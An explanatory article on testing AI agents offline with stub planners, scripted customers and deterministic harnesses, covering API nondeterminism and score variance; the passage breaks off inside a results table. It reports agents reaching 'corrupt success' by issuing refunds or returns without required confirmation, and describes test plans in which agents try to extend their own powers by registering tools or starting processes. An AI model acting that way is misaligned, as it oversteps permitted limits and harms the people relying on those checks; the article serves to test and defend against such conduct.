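# Evaluating AI agents without live model APIs: stub planners, scripted users and reproducible harnesses

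## What an offline agent evaluation replaces

An AI agent is a system in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, such as calling a software tool or messaging a person, until a task ends. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and book travel. To evaluate an agent, someone gives it a task, lets it run and checks whether it succeeded.

Testing an agent with every part live is awkward. Every attempt costs money in model calls, somebody has to play the customer, and a task that passed this morning can fail this afternoon although nobody changed anything. So developers often swap parts of the test for something cheaper and more predictable. A fixed program, called a stub planner, takes the place of the language model, and a script takes the place of the customer. An evaluation is offline if no part of it calls a live model or an outside service. Running tests this way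 can save a lot of time. Phoenix's *Mock the LLM, Keep the Tools Real* describes a slideshow-making agent that needed ninety seconds for a full run with a live model, and a few tens of milliseconds once a prepared list of tool calls replaced the model's choices.

An offline evaluation no longer tests the model's behaviour, which is usually what people most want to know about. How much this matters depends on which parts the evaluation replaces and what it replaces them with.

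### The parts of a test

The planner is the part of the agent that decides the next action. In a deployed agent, it is a language model. The scaffold is the ordinary code around the planner that assembles the prompt, passes tool calls to the right function, checks permissions and keeps memory. Tools are the functions the planner can call, and the environment state is whatever those functions read and change, such as the rows of an orders database. The user is the person the agent talks to, or a stand-in for that person. The oracle is the rule that determines whether a run passed. The harness is the program that sets all this up, starts the agent, records the messages, calls and results in a trace, and applies the oracle.

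Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the oracle a "grader", the trace a "transcript" and the scaffold an "agent harness". It also points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the scaffold and the model together. A bad score can therefore come from either, and a developer can look for bugs in the scaffold without a model.

The oracle has to check the state of the environment rather than rely on the agent's account of what it did. An agent may say at the end of a conversation that it has booked a flight, but Anthropic defines the outcome as whether the reservation exists in the database. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) similarly recommends reading the test mail server's log instead of asking the model whether it sent an email. It also recommends that the harness wipe the environment before every trial, because files or records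 left over from one run can raise or lower the score of the next.

### A refund agent

A shop's support agent might be allowed to issue a refund only after the customer confirms the amount. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes a similar rule in its simulated customer-service tasks. Its retail policy requires the agent to list the details of any consequential change and get an explicit yes before making it.

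The refund agent can send ordinary messages, and it has three tools:

- `get_order(order_id)` returns the items, the price paid and the delivery status. It changes nothing.
- `quote_refund(order_id, amount)` sends the customer a fixed message that states the amount and asks for a yes or no. The scaffold stores the quote as pending.
- `issue_refund(order_id, amount)` writes a refund into the database.

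The scaffold checks for confirmation. If the customer's next message after a quote is "yes", the scaffold marks the quote as confirmed; any other reply cancels it. A call to `issue_refund` goes through only if the order and the amount both match a confirmed quote, and each confirmation works once. Otherwise the planner gets an error and the database doesn't change. This rule is too crude for a real shop, since "yes please" counts as a no, but it suits a test because every case has one right answer.

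In the basic task, order A17 is a delivered kettle that cost $40, and the customer wants a refund. The oracle passes a run if two conditions hold. The final database must contain exactly one refund, $40 on A17, with no other row changed. The trace must show a $40 quote for A17, then the customer's yes, then the successful `issue_refund` call.

The second condition is needed because the final database looks the same whether or not the agent asked first. Yao and colleagues grade the final database and whatever information the customer needed to hear, and they concede that an agent can get full marks after issuing a return without confirmation. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for reaching the right end state by a route that breaks a mandatory rule. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) gives a milder case from *τ²-Bench* (2025), the successor to τ-bench. An airline agent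 earned the full reward of 1.0, but AgentPex, a checker that compares traces with required procedures, marked it down to 85 because the agent never looked the reservation up again to make sure that a cancellation had gone through. It is debatable whether skipping that check is a failure, but issuing a refund without confirmation plainly is one in this shop.

The oracle takes the order of events from the trace and does not use the scaffold's own record of what the customer confirmed. If it did, a bug that marked quotes as confirmed too early would cause the same error in both the check and the oracle.

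### One run as a product

A run is a chain of choices by three parties, and its probability is a product of three kinds of term. Write hₜ for the history at step t, meaning everything in the trace so far. The planner picks an action aₜ with probability π(aₜ | hₜ). If the action is a message, the user sends a reply uₜ with probability U(uₜ | cₜ), where cₜ is the user's goal plus the part of the history that the user can see. If the action is a tool call, the environment returns a result oₜ and moves from state sₜ to state sₜ₊₁ with probability E(oₜ, sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). For the whole run:

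P(run) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) · U(uₜ | cₜ) · E(oₜ, sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

A party with nothing to do at step t contributes a factor of 1.

Work on training agents commonly uses a version with two terms, one for the agent's policy and one for everything outside it, as in *BACAM* (2026), a paper on merging agent models. The split of the outside world into user and environment follows τ-bench, where the tools are Python functions that give the same result for the same call and state, but a language model writes the customer's messages, so the replies vary. The simulated customer can't see the tool calls, so U depends on cₜ and not on the full history. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) restates this set-up and uses the split to locate failures. It assigns wrong tool arguments to the agent's action, for example, and an invented customer message to what the agent observed. In τ²-Bench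 the customer also has tools, such as a switch for mobile data on a simulated phone, so U has to cover actions as well as messages.

The scaffold has no term of its own because it is ordinary code and should do the same thing each time it gets the same input. But it affects the other terms, because it turns hₜ into the planner's prompt and controls whether aₜ reaches a tool.

Each substitute turns one of the three terms into a fixed function, which is a distribution that puts all its probability on one output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the live model quotes the refund first in 95 runs out of 100 and tries to refund straight away in the other 5, and that customers answer a quote with a bare "yes" 80 times out of 100. If everything else is certain, the clean run (look up the order, quote, yes, refund) has probability 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. Scripting the customer to answer yes raises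 this to 0.95. Adding a stub planner that always quotes first raises it to 1, so every run produces the same trace.

Using a stub does not make the 5 runs in 100 safe. A developer can write a second stub that always skips the quote, to test whether the confirmation check blocks the refund. This is quicker than waiting for a live model to skip the quote. But offline runs cannot measure the 5% rate, however many there are, because the developer decides how often the stub skips the quote.

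### What can stand in for each part

Substitutes run from a fixed output to the real thing, roughly in order of realism:

| Part | Fixed output | Rule-based program | Recording | Language-model simulation | Real thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | A list of actions, served in order | If-then rules that read the last result | Model outputs saved from an earlier run | A cheaper model | The deployed model |
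| User | Messages written in advance | Rules that pick a reply to the agent's question | A past customer's messages | A model with a goal and instructions | A customer |
| Tools and state | One canned result per call | A small database with working functions | Saved tool results | A model that writes plausible results | The shop's own systems |
| Oracle | A match with one expected text | Code that checks the state and the trace | Comparison with a saved good run | A model that grades the trace | A human reviewer |

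The scaffold isn't in the table because most offline tests are meant to test it, so they use the real one. The first three columns are offline, and so is part of the last, since a shop can run its own tool code against a test database on a laptop. A test can also combine columns. Phoenix fixes the planner's choices and runs the real tools, except at steps where a tool is slow or costs money, where the harness supplies a canned result.

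The ordering is only rough. A recording contains what a real model or customer wrote, but it can't react if the agent does something new, whereas a handful of rules can. For tools and state, a program may well be more faithful than a language model. A forty-line refund database covers little of a real shop, but it doesn't invent information. Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, built a test at PayPal in which language models play the customer and the tools and also keep track of what the database would contain. They did this because coding such an environment by hand takes so much work. They cite an earlier benchmark, AppWorld, whose builders wrote about 60,000 lines of code for the engine and 40,000 for the benchmark over 14 months. Even with carefully specified scenarios, the simulated tools invented unsupported information at a rate of 1.33%,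 and the simulated customer at 0.67%. Those rates are low, but they rose as the researchers removed facts from the scenarios.

Software testers have made this kind of substitution for decades, and their terms for it are common in agent testing. A test double is any stand-in for a real component. A stub returns values that the tester set in advance. A mock also checks how the other code uses it, and fails the test if the calls are wrong. A fake is a working but simplified version. For the refund agent's payment service, a stub would answer "success" to any request, a mock would fail the test if the scaffold paid twice or paid the wrong amount, and a fake would keep a small ledger and reject a refund larger than the order. People use these terms loosely. Meszaros (2008), in *Mocks, Fakes, Stubs and Dummies*, compared other authors' terms and found that some used "fake", "dummy" or "mock" for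 what Meszaros calls a stub. Phoenix's "mock the LLM" is a stub by the definitions above.

In *Test Doubles*, an account of practice at Google, Trenk and Bly use "fidelity" to mean how closely a test double behaves like the component it replaces. They prefer the real component whenever it is fast, deterministic and has simple dependencies. Google's engineers had learned this from years of tests with mocks that needed constant upkeep and rarely found bugs. A live model is neither fast nor deterministic, so there is a good case for replacing it, but the refund tools are probably better left real.

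### Repeatable and still wrong

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that awards badges to papers with checked results, defines three kinds of stable result. In ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging*, a result is repeatable if the same team can obtain it again, to a stated precision, with the same setup. Under ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a result is reproducible if a different team gets it with the original team's materials, and replicable if a different team gets it with materials built independently. Before that change, ACM used "reproducible" and "replicable" the other way round, and older computing papers may do the same.

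A live evaluation can be repeatable within a stated precision. If a team reports a 60% pass rate, plus or minus five points, and a second run falls within that range, the team has repeated its result. Offline tests are usually held to a stricter standard, in which every run must produce the same trace, event by event. The refund test is reproducible if someone outside the team can download the harness and get the same verdict. To replicate it, that person would write a new database, script and confirmation check from the description alone.

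Validity, the degree to which a result supports the claim drawn from it, is a separate matter. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that returns empty responses passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, against 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o. Some of the tasks ask for things that the airline's policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome for those tasks is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes them.

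That agent is a stub planner, about the simplest one possible. Its score is repeatable because the database and the grade stay the same whatever the simulated customer writes. On pass^k, the chance that k attempts at a task all succeed, it gets 38% for every k. GPT-4o, on the retail tasks of the same benchmark, fell from about 61% for one attempt to about 25% for eight. Any team could reproduce the 38%, but it would not be evidence that the agent can serve airline customers.

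Zhu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of validity. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and the do-nothing agent is a case where this fails. Outcome validity means that a passing grade indicates success, which isn't true when an unconfirmed return gets full marks. A good result can also get a failing grade. Anthropic reports that its Opus 4.5 model found a loophole in a τ²-Bench airline policy, got the customer a better result than the task's author had foreseen, and failed the test as written.

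Adding a second task, in which the customer answers "no" to the quote, exposes the refund agent's evaluation to the do-nothing problem. The correct final database contains no refund, so a planner that never acts would pass if the oracle checked only the database. The oracle for this task therefore also requires the trace to contain a $40 quote followed by the customer's "no". A planner that quotes $40 and always stops would still pass, but it would fail the original task, where the customer says "yes".

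## Why runs against live model APIs do not repeat

If a developer gives the refund agent the same task twice through a provider's API, the two traces may differ, even with an identical database, script and scaffold. Sampling makes the model's output partly random, the results of arithmetic on the provider's servers depend on how busy the servers are, and the provider sometimes changes the model. An agent amplifies these differences because each action affects the model's next input.

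### Sampling

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For every token i that could come next, it computes a score zᵢ. The decoder, which is the code that picks the token, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which the developer traditionally sets. Lower temperatures favour the highest-scoring token, and at zero the decoder always takes it.

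Suppose the refund agent has just looked up the order, and its next token will almost certainly begin a call to either `quote_refund` or `issue_refund`. The token for `quote_refund` scores 3 points higher. At a temperature of 1, the odds are e³ to 1, or about 20 to 1, so the agent asks the customer first in about 95% of runs. Sampling alone may explain the other 5%, in which it skips the quote. At a temperature of 0.5, the share of runs in which it asks first rises to 99.8%, and at 2 it falls to 82%.

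The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed, so even a sampled run is repeatable in principle. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, list what has to stay fixed: the model's weights, its input, the decoding procedure, the state of the generator and the numerical environment. Someone calling an API controls only some of these. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* promises only a "best effort" to repeat a response when the developer fixes the seed.

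Developers who wanted steadier tests have usually set the temperature to zero, but several of the newest models don't allow it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says that the October 2026 version of its API removed the temperature setting, and that earlier versions reject any non-default value for Claude 4.7 and later models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to delete the setting unless they turn reasoning off, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't support turning it off. Schmalbach reports in a post on Google's migration guide that Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores the setting, so an old test harness can keep requesting temperature zero without getting it.

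### Numerical differences at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero, where that option is available, removes the random draw, but outputs still differ in practice. The best-known explanation is in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025.

Differences between runs start with rounding. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three digits can get two different totals for 100 + 0.4 + 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 after each addition and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101.

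A language model computes a huge number of long sums for every token. Programs called kernels divide this work among the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU). If there are enough sums to keep every core busy, a kernel can give each core whole sums. Otherwise, it splits each sum into pieces, computes them on different cores and adds the partial results. This is faster than leaving cores idle, but it changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding.

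The number of sums depends on how many requests the server is handling. Servers group requests that arrive together into batches, whose size varies with traffic. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different scores at noon and at midnight because other customers' traffic has changed. The difference is usually far too small to matter, but if the top two tokens are nearly tied, it can swap their order, and the model then continues from a different text.

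A model server is deterministic if its input includes every customer's requests, but no single customer sees all of them. For ordinary language model inference, Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that results vary because GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same data, gives exactly the same answer each time.

A kernel is batch-invariant if the result for one request doesn't depend on how many others share the batch. To achieve this, programmers have to use the same order of addition every time and accept that some cores will be idle. The attention step, in which the model combines information from earlier tokens, is the hardest case because its sums grow with the length of the text. A standard kernel might divide 1,000 entries into four pieces of 250 on a quiet server and into a different number of pieces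 on a busy one. A batch-invariant kernel fixes the piece size, for example at 256, so 1,000 entries are always split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

To measure the effect, the company asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

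That result comes from one prompt to one model. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B, first one at a time and then in batches under realistic traffic. The two outputs typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512. After the first mismatch, few tokens matched. A token-by-token comparison overstates the difference, because one extra word shifts every token after it, but as in the Feynman test, differences started rarely and then persisted.

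Above temperature zero, numerical differences matter most when the likeliest tokens are far from certain. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports a significant effect on tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and a negligible one near 0 or 1. These differences would therefore probably barely change the refund agent's 95% probability of asking first.

Prefix caching, like batch size, can make runs differ. An agent resends a growing conversation at every step, so servers often save their work on the part they have already processed. This changes how much the server computes at once. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tests cached against uncached prompts with only one request on the server at a time, so other people's traffic can't affect the results. It also cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed.

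### Models that change or disappear

On 8 October 2026, Google deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash and announced that requests for it would automatically go to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A harness configured with the old name would keep running, but its scores would come from the new model. If the scores fell that week, the developer might well look for a bug in the scaffold.

When a provider shuts down a model, at least the test fails visibly. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, and requests to a retired model return an error. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires less. However, it announced the end of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months ahead. Preview models can be retired with two weeks' notice.

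These periods are short by the standards of research. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, April 2026) compared six models. Anthropic retired one of them, Claude Sonnet 4, in June, and OpenAI will shut down four more on 14 January 2027. That will leave only Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can run because Meta published its weights. Another team could still download Yagubyan's code and traces but couldn't collect most of the data again through the ordinary APIs. Anthropic acknowledges that retirement cuts researchers off from models they need for comparisons. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make old models available again at some point.

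### Small differences over many steps

If each step of a run has a 99% chance of matching the previous run, given that all earlier steps matched, a 50-step run has about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of matching throughout. Once two runs diverge, they are unlikely to converge again, because the model's input now contains a different history and the tool results may differ too.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, studied this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a real problem in a software project and unit tests judge the fix. They tested three open-weight models with two scaffolds, at both the recommended temperature and zero, and ran each combination ten times on every task, for a total of 60,000 runs with about 31 tool calls each.

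The runs began to differ almost immediately. When the model DeepSWE-preview ran with a minimal scaffold called nano-agent, the median first difference came at token 5 at the recommended temperature and at token 56 at temperature zero, still near the start of a long run. Two temperature-zero runs of another model, Qwen3-32B, shared their first 93 tokens of reasoning about Django, a web framework. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

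A coding environment can vary too, for example in how long a command takes, so these runs don't isolate the model. Yagubyan isolated it by building ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input. The agent got one instruction and no further user messages. In the product formula for a run, only π, the planner's choice, could therefore vary. Each of the six models attempted 19 tasks ten times at a temperature of 1, which produced 1,140 traces.

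Yagubyan measured tool sequence similarity and argument consistency. Tool sequence similarity compares the order of tool names in two runs. It is 1 minus the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other, divided by the length of the longer list. If the refund agent looks up the order twice in one run and once in the other, and the runs otherwise match, the lists have four and three entries and the similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Argument consistency compares the inputs to two calls. It is the number of name-and-value pairs the calls share, divided by the number that appear in either. Two quotes for order A17, one of $40 and one of $45, share one pair out of three and score 0.33.

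On average, sequence similarity was 0.87 and argument consistency 0.69. The models mostly used the same tools in the same order but varied more in the arguments they passed. Argument consistency was 0.52 for vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", and 0.72 for clear ones. The final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time, so a test that expects an exact sentence will usually fail even when the agent has worked correctly.

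Yagubyan also found that when a model used similar tool sequences across runs of a task, it was correct 90.2% of the time, against 61.2% when the sequences were less consistent. Variation in arguments had no significant link with correctness, and Yagubyan concludes that it is benign. That conclusion would be dangerous for the refund agent, because the refund amount is an argument. The scoring also makes the result somewhat more likely. It requires certain tools, so a run that leaves one out is both inconsistent and wrong, but it accepts any argument that fits an expected pattern. Yagubyan's finding that 60% of divergences began in the first two steps needs similar care, because even the hard tasks averaged only three tool calls.

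### How far a benchmark score moves

Different traces can still lead to the same result, so what a developer needs to know is how much the score changes. Let pᵢ be the chance that the agent passes task i in a single attempt. Over n tasks,

pass@1 = (1/n) Σ pᵢ

pass^k = (1/n) Σ pᵢᵏ

Pass@1 is the average chance that one attempt succeeds. Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed, and it matters more to a shop because the shop will face the same kind of request many times.

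pᵢ is unknown, so developers estimate it from repeated runs. If task i passed cᵢ times out of m, it contributes cᵢ/m to the estimate of pass@1. For pass^k it contributes C(cᵢ, k) / C(m, k), the share of groups of k runs, chosen from the m, in which every run passed. Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A task that passed 8 times out of 10 contributes 56/252, or 22%, to pass^5.

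Bjarnason and colleagues report that DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4% and a pass^5 of 15.5% with R2E-Gym, the more elaborate of the two scaffolds. If all tasks had been equally hard, pass^5 would have been about 0.5% (0.344⁵). The actual figure is much higher because the agent solved some tasks nearly every time and others only occasionally.

Most published results come from one run per task. Across the twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature, the best and worst of ten such runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero didn't make the scores steadier, and for Qwen3-32B with nano-agent the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. It also lowered the score of DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, which solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. A developer who tests at temperature zero but uses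 1 in production is therefore evaluating a different agent from the one users get.

Simple probability accounts for swings of this size. Each task adds either 1/n or nothing to the score. A result that is 1 with chance pᵢ and 0 otherwise has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and if the tasks are independent, their variances add up:

Var(score) = (1/n²) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

A task that the agent always passes or always fails adds nothing to the variance in the number of tasks passed, and a task it passes half the time adds the most, 0.25. If a benchmark has 100 tasks, and the agent has a 0.5 chance of passing each of 40 while the outcome of the other 60 is certain, that variance is 40 × 0.25 = 10. The variance of the pass rate is then 10/100² = 0.001, and its standard deviation is about 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points. Two runs of this agent, unchanged, would differ by five points or more almost a third of the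 time.

For 500 tasks, the formula gives a standard deviation of at most 2.2 points, reached only if every task has a 50% chance of success. Bjarnason and colleagues observed between 0.7 and 1.8, with a median of 1.5. At the median, two random runs would differ by about 1.7 points on average. The 6.0-point gap is larger than a developer would usually see because it compares the most extreme pair of ten runs in the most variable combination. But many papers report improvements of two or three points based on single runs, and differences of that size could easily be luck.

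The formula treats the tasks as fixed. If the 100 tasks are a sample of what customers might ask, and the question is how the agent would do on other requests, the choice of tasks adds uncertainty. If the agent always passes the 60 certain tasks, the average score is 80%, and the standard deviation rises from 3.2 to √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4.0 points. Rerunning the same 100 tasks cannot remove this added uncertainty.

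### Steadier results with the model still in the test

A developer can leave the live model in place and measure the variation. Averaging m runs divides the standard deviation by √m, so ten runs of the 100-task benchmark bring 3.2 points down to 1.0, and the 95% interval is roughly two points either side of the average. To compare two agents, the number of runs that each one needs is about

m = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

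where σ is the standard deviation of a single-run score and δ is the difference to detect. The constants correspond to a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of noticing a real difference. At a σ of 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a two-point improvement takes 9 runs per agent and a one-point improvement takes 36. Their runs used about 430,000 tokens per task, so 9 runs of 500 tasks for each of two agents would come to some 3.8 billion tokens.

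Finding rare failures this way takes many runs. If the refund agent skips the quote 5% of the time, a developer needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. A confidence interval also covers only the conditions of the runs behind it. An interval from ten runs in one week of October doesn't account for a model update in November or, if a language model plays the customer, for the effect of using a different model for that role.

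Pinning the model version guards against silent updates. The developer requests a dated release, such as `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14`, instead of a general name that the provider may point at a newer model. This takes almost no effort to set up, but it works only until the provider retires that release, and the developer then has to establish a new baseline. Pinning also does not prevent variation caused by sampling or batch size, and it helps only if the production agent uses the same version.

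A developer who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware has much more control. Nobody else can retire the model, and batch-invariant kernels can make its output identical from run to run, though they slow it down. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab with a small model on one GPU, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds normally, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 with a better attention kernel. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode, built on these kernels, for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the mode's overhead at about 34%.

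The slowdown can be larger on a shared server. When Gond and colleagues sent SGLang eleven requests at once and only one needed a repeatable answer, total output fell from 931 tokens a second to 415, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels. Their alternative, LLM-42, generates text at full speed, rechecks it in fixed-size blocks and goes back to the last matching token if anything differs. More than half of requests needed no correction. The extra work is proportional to the share of requests that need repeatable answers, so LLM-42 saves the most on a server that also handles ordinary traffic, and less in an evaluation where every answer must be repeatable.

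Deterministic mode may slow agents more than these timings suggest. *Same Request, Different Answer* points out that SGLang's developers measured the slowdown with prefix caching switched off, and agents benefit from caching more than most applications. A different GPU or a different version of the underlying software can also change the rounding, so another team may be unable to reproduce a result that the original team can repeat. A company whose production agent runs on Claude or GPT-6 can't self-host that model, and a substitute will behave differently.

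Even a perfectly deterministic run shows only one of the things the agent might do. If the customer writes "I'd like my money back" instead of "refund please", the model may take a different branch. With deterministic kernels, the developer can turn sampling back on and run each task with twenty different seeds. If the tools and the database start from the same state each time, this gives an estimate of the failure rate, and the developer can reproduce any failure exactly by rerunning it with the same seed.

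## Stub planners: scripted decisions that drive the agent's real code

A developer who can't make a live model's responses repeatable can replace the model in tests with a few lines of ordinary code. The scaffold only needs something that accepts a prompt and a list of tools and returns the next action. *Model APIs* documents this interface for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework. The interface's central function, `generate`, takes the messages so far, the available tools, a rule about whether the model must use a tool, and settings such as output length. It returns the model's reply.

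A stub planner provides the same function but takes its replies from a script. The scaffold assembles the prompt as usual and passes it to the stub, which saves a copy and returns the next scripted action. The scaffold handles that action as if a model had chosen it. It checks permissions, runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the stub again. When the script reaches its final message, the loop ends and the harness checks the database and the trace.

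For the refund agent, the stub and a simplified version of the scaffold's loop look like this:

```
# Test code: stands in for the model
class ListStub:
    def __init__(self, script):
        self.script = script
        self.seen = []                       # everything the scaffold sent

    def generate(self, messages, tools):
        self.seen.append(copy(messages, tools))
        if len(self.seen) > len(self.script):
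            raise ScriptExhausted
        return self.script[len(self.seen) - 1]

# Production code: the same with a stub or a live model
def run_agent(model, db, customer):
    messages = [POLICY, customer.opening()]
    while True:
        action = model.generate(messages, TOOLS)
        messages.append(action)
        if action is a final message:
            return messages
        messages.append(execute(action, db))  # includes the confirmation check
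        if action is quote_refund:
            reply = customer.reply()
            record_reply(reply)               # "yes" confirms the pending quote
            messages.append(reply)
```

Two scripts cover the confirmation rule:

```
confirm_first = [get_order("A17"), quote_refund("A17", 40),
                 issue_refund("A17", 40), final("Your refund is on its way.")]

skip_quote    = [get_order("A17"),
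                 issue_refund("A17", 40), final("Your refund is on its way.")]
```

With `confirm_first`, the first action reads the test database and returns the record of a delivered kettle at $40. The second sends the quote, the scripted customer answers "yes", and the scaffold marks the quote as confirmed. The refund matches that quote, so the tool writes it to the database. The run passes both parts of the oracle for the basic task.

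With `skip_quote`, the scaffold finds no confirmed quote, returns an error and leaves the database unchanged. The last action is fixed, so the customer is still told that a refund is on its way. That message is false, but this test is about the check and needs its own oracle. The test passes only if the database contains no refund and the trace contains both the attempted `issue_refund` and an error that gives the missing confirmation as the reason. The trace conditions rule out a planner that does nothing.

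A developer needs both scripts. If somebody deletes the confirmation check, only `skip_quote` fails, because the plan in `confirm_first` never breaks the rule. If a bug makes the scaffold reject every refund for lack of confirmation, only `confirm_first` fails.

Tests can also check the saved prompts. SoftwareMill's *Testing agents* describes a stub that records the system prompt and each tool's description and exact schema (the formal list of its arguments and their types). A test can therefore detect that a scaffold has dropped the refund policy from the prompt. Finding out how a model would behave without the policy requires a live run.

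### Fixed lists and stubs that react

`ListStub`, the simplest design, can run out of actions. SoftwareMill treats this as an error, reasoning that extra calls usually mean a bug in the loop. The test tools from Temporal, which makes software for running long workflows, restart the script instead. This is convenient when a test needs the same reply many times, but it could hide a scaffold that calls the model twice as often as it should. A loop can also stop too early, so the harness should check that no actions are left over.

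If the scaffold silently discards a reply and requests another, the stub returns the next action in its script, and every later action arrives one step early. The agent framework Junjo avoids this by never retrying silently, so each step in the script corresponds to exactly one model call. Its scripts can also include simulated API errors, which let a developer test how the agent handles a provider failure halfway through a task.

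A fixed list also ignores whatever the tools return. Suppose a bug makes `get_order` report the kettle's price as $400. `confirm_first` quotes and refunds $40 regardless, and the test passes. A stub that reads the last message would catch the bug:

```
def refund_rules(messages, tools):
    last = messages[-1]
    if last is the customer's opening message: return get_order("A17")
    if last is an order:          return quote_refund("A17", last.price)
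    if last is "yes":             return issue_refund("A17", the quoted amount)
    if last is "no" or an error:  return final("I haven't made a refund.")
    return final("Your refund is on its way.")
```

The stub planner is a small state machine whose state is the last message. If it quoted a refund of $400 when the correct amount was $40, the scripted customer would agree, but the oracle would fail the run. The oracle has to take the expected amount from the task, because if it only compared the refund with the quote, both would be $400 and the run would pass.

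Several frameworks support stubs of this kind. Akka's *Class TestModelProvider* chooses replies by testing conditions on the input, and Genkit's *Function mockModel* computes each reply from the request. These stubs need more test code, which can have its own bugs. For example, the rules above fail if the customer answers the quote with "How long will it take?" No condition matches, so the last line promises a refund that the agent hasn't made.

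A third design needs no script. Pydantic's *Unit testing* describes `TestModel`, which by default calls every tool the agent has and fills in the arguments from their schemas. The guide's example is a weather agent whose one tool looks up historic records for past dates and a forecast for future ones. `TestModel` always supplies the location "a" and the date 1 January 2024, so the forecast branch never runs. The guide tests that branch by replacing `TestModel` with a function that extracts the date from the user's prompt. For the refund agent, a stub like `TestModel` would confirm that all three tools are connected, but it would look up an order that doesn't exist and never produce a valid refund.

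### Where the plans come from

A correct plan tests whether the agent's code permits legitimate work. Some benchmarks supply one with each task. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) introduces a web-agent benchmark of the same name. Each of its 1,800 tasks has a stored solution and a fixed random seed for the simulated website. The same action in the same state always has the same result, so replaying the solution is an easy way to check whether a task is solvable and whether its oracle accepts a right answer.

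An unsafe plan, such as `skip_quote`, tests whether the code stops what it should, but handwritten plans contain only the misbehaviour that somebody thought of. *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (2026) partly avoids this limitation by taking some of its fixed plans from a planner's earlier output, put into a standard format.

Either kind of plan can go stale when a tool's schema changes. If a developer renames `amount` to `amount_cents`, `confirm_first` fails at once, so the problem is obvious. `skip_quote` could keep passing even after the confirmation check has stopped working, because the scaffold still rejects its refund, now for the unknown argument. Its oracle should therefore require the specific reason for the rejection.

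Scripts also can't show what the real agent would do after a customer refuses. If the customer answers "no", `confirm_first` tries to issue the refund anyway, which makes it a decent unsafe plan for a second test. `refund_rules` stops, but only because its author decided that it should. A live model might apologise and stop, offer a smaller refund, or look for another tool that moves money.

### Agent libOS: scripted and live results

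*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) applied scripted plans to a much larger system. Agent libOS is a runtime, the layer of code that carries out an agent's tool calls. In many agents, the function behind a tool such as `write_file` is the only control on what the model writes to disk. Agent libOS checks permission when an operation accesses a file, a command line or a remote service, so a model that is given a tool doesn't also get authority over everything the tool could reach.

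The offline suite has 33 tasks. Each one declares which effects are allowed and which are forbidden, and supplies a fixed plan and an oracle. Some plans try to extend the agent's own powers, for example by registering a new tool or starting a child process. Zhang ran the same plans through the full runtime, three simplified wrappers and three versions of the runtime with one mechanism removed:

| Version | Tasks completed | Tasks safe | Unauthorised effects | Allowed actions wrongly denied |
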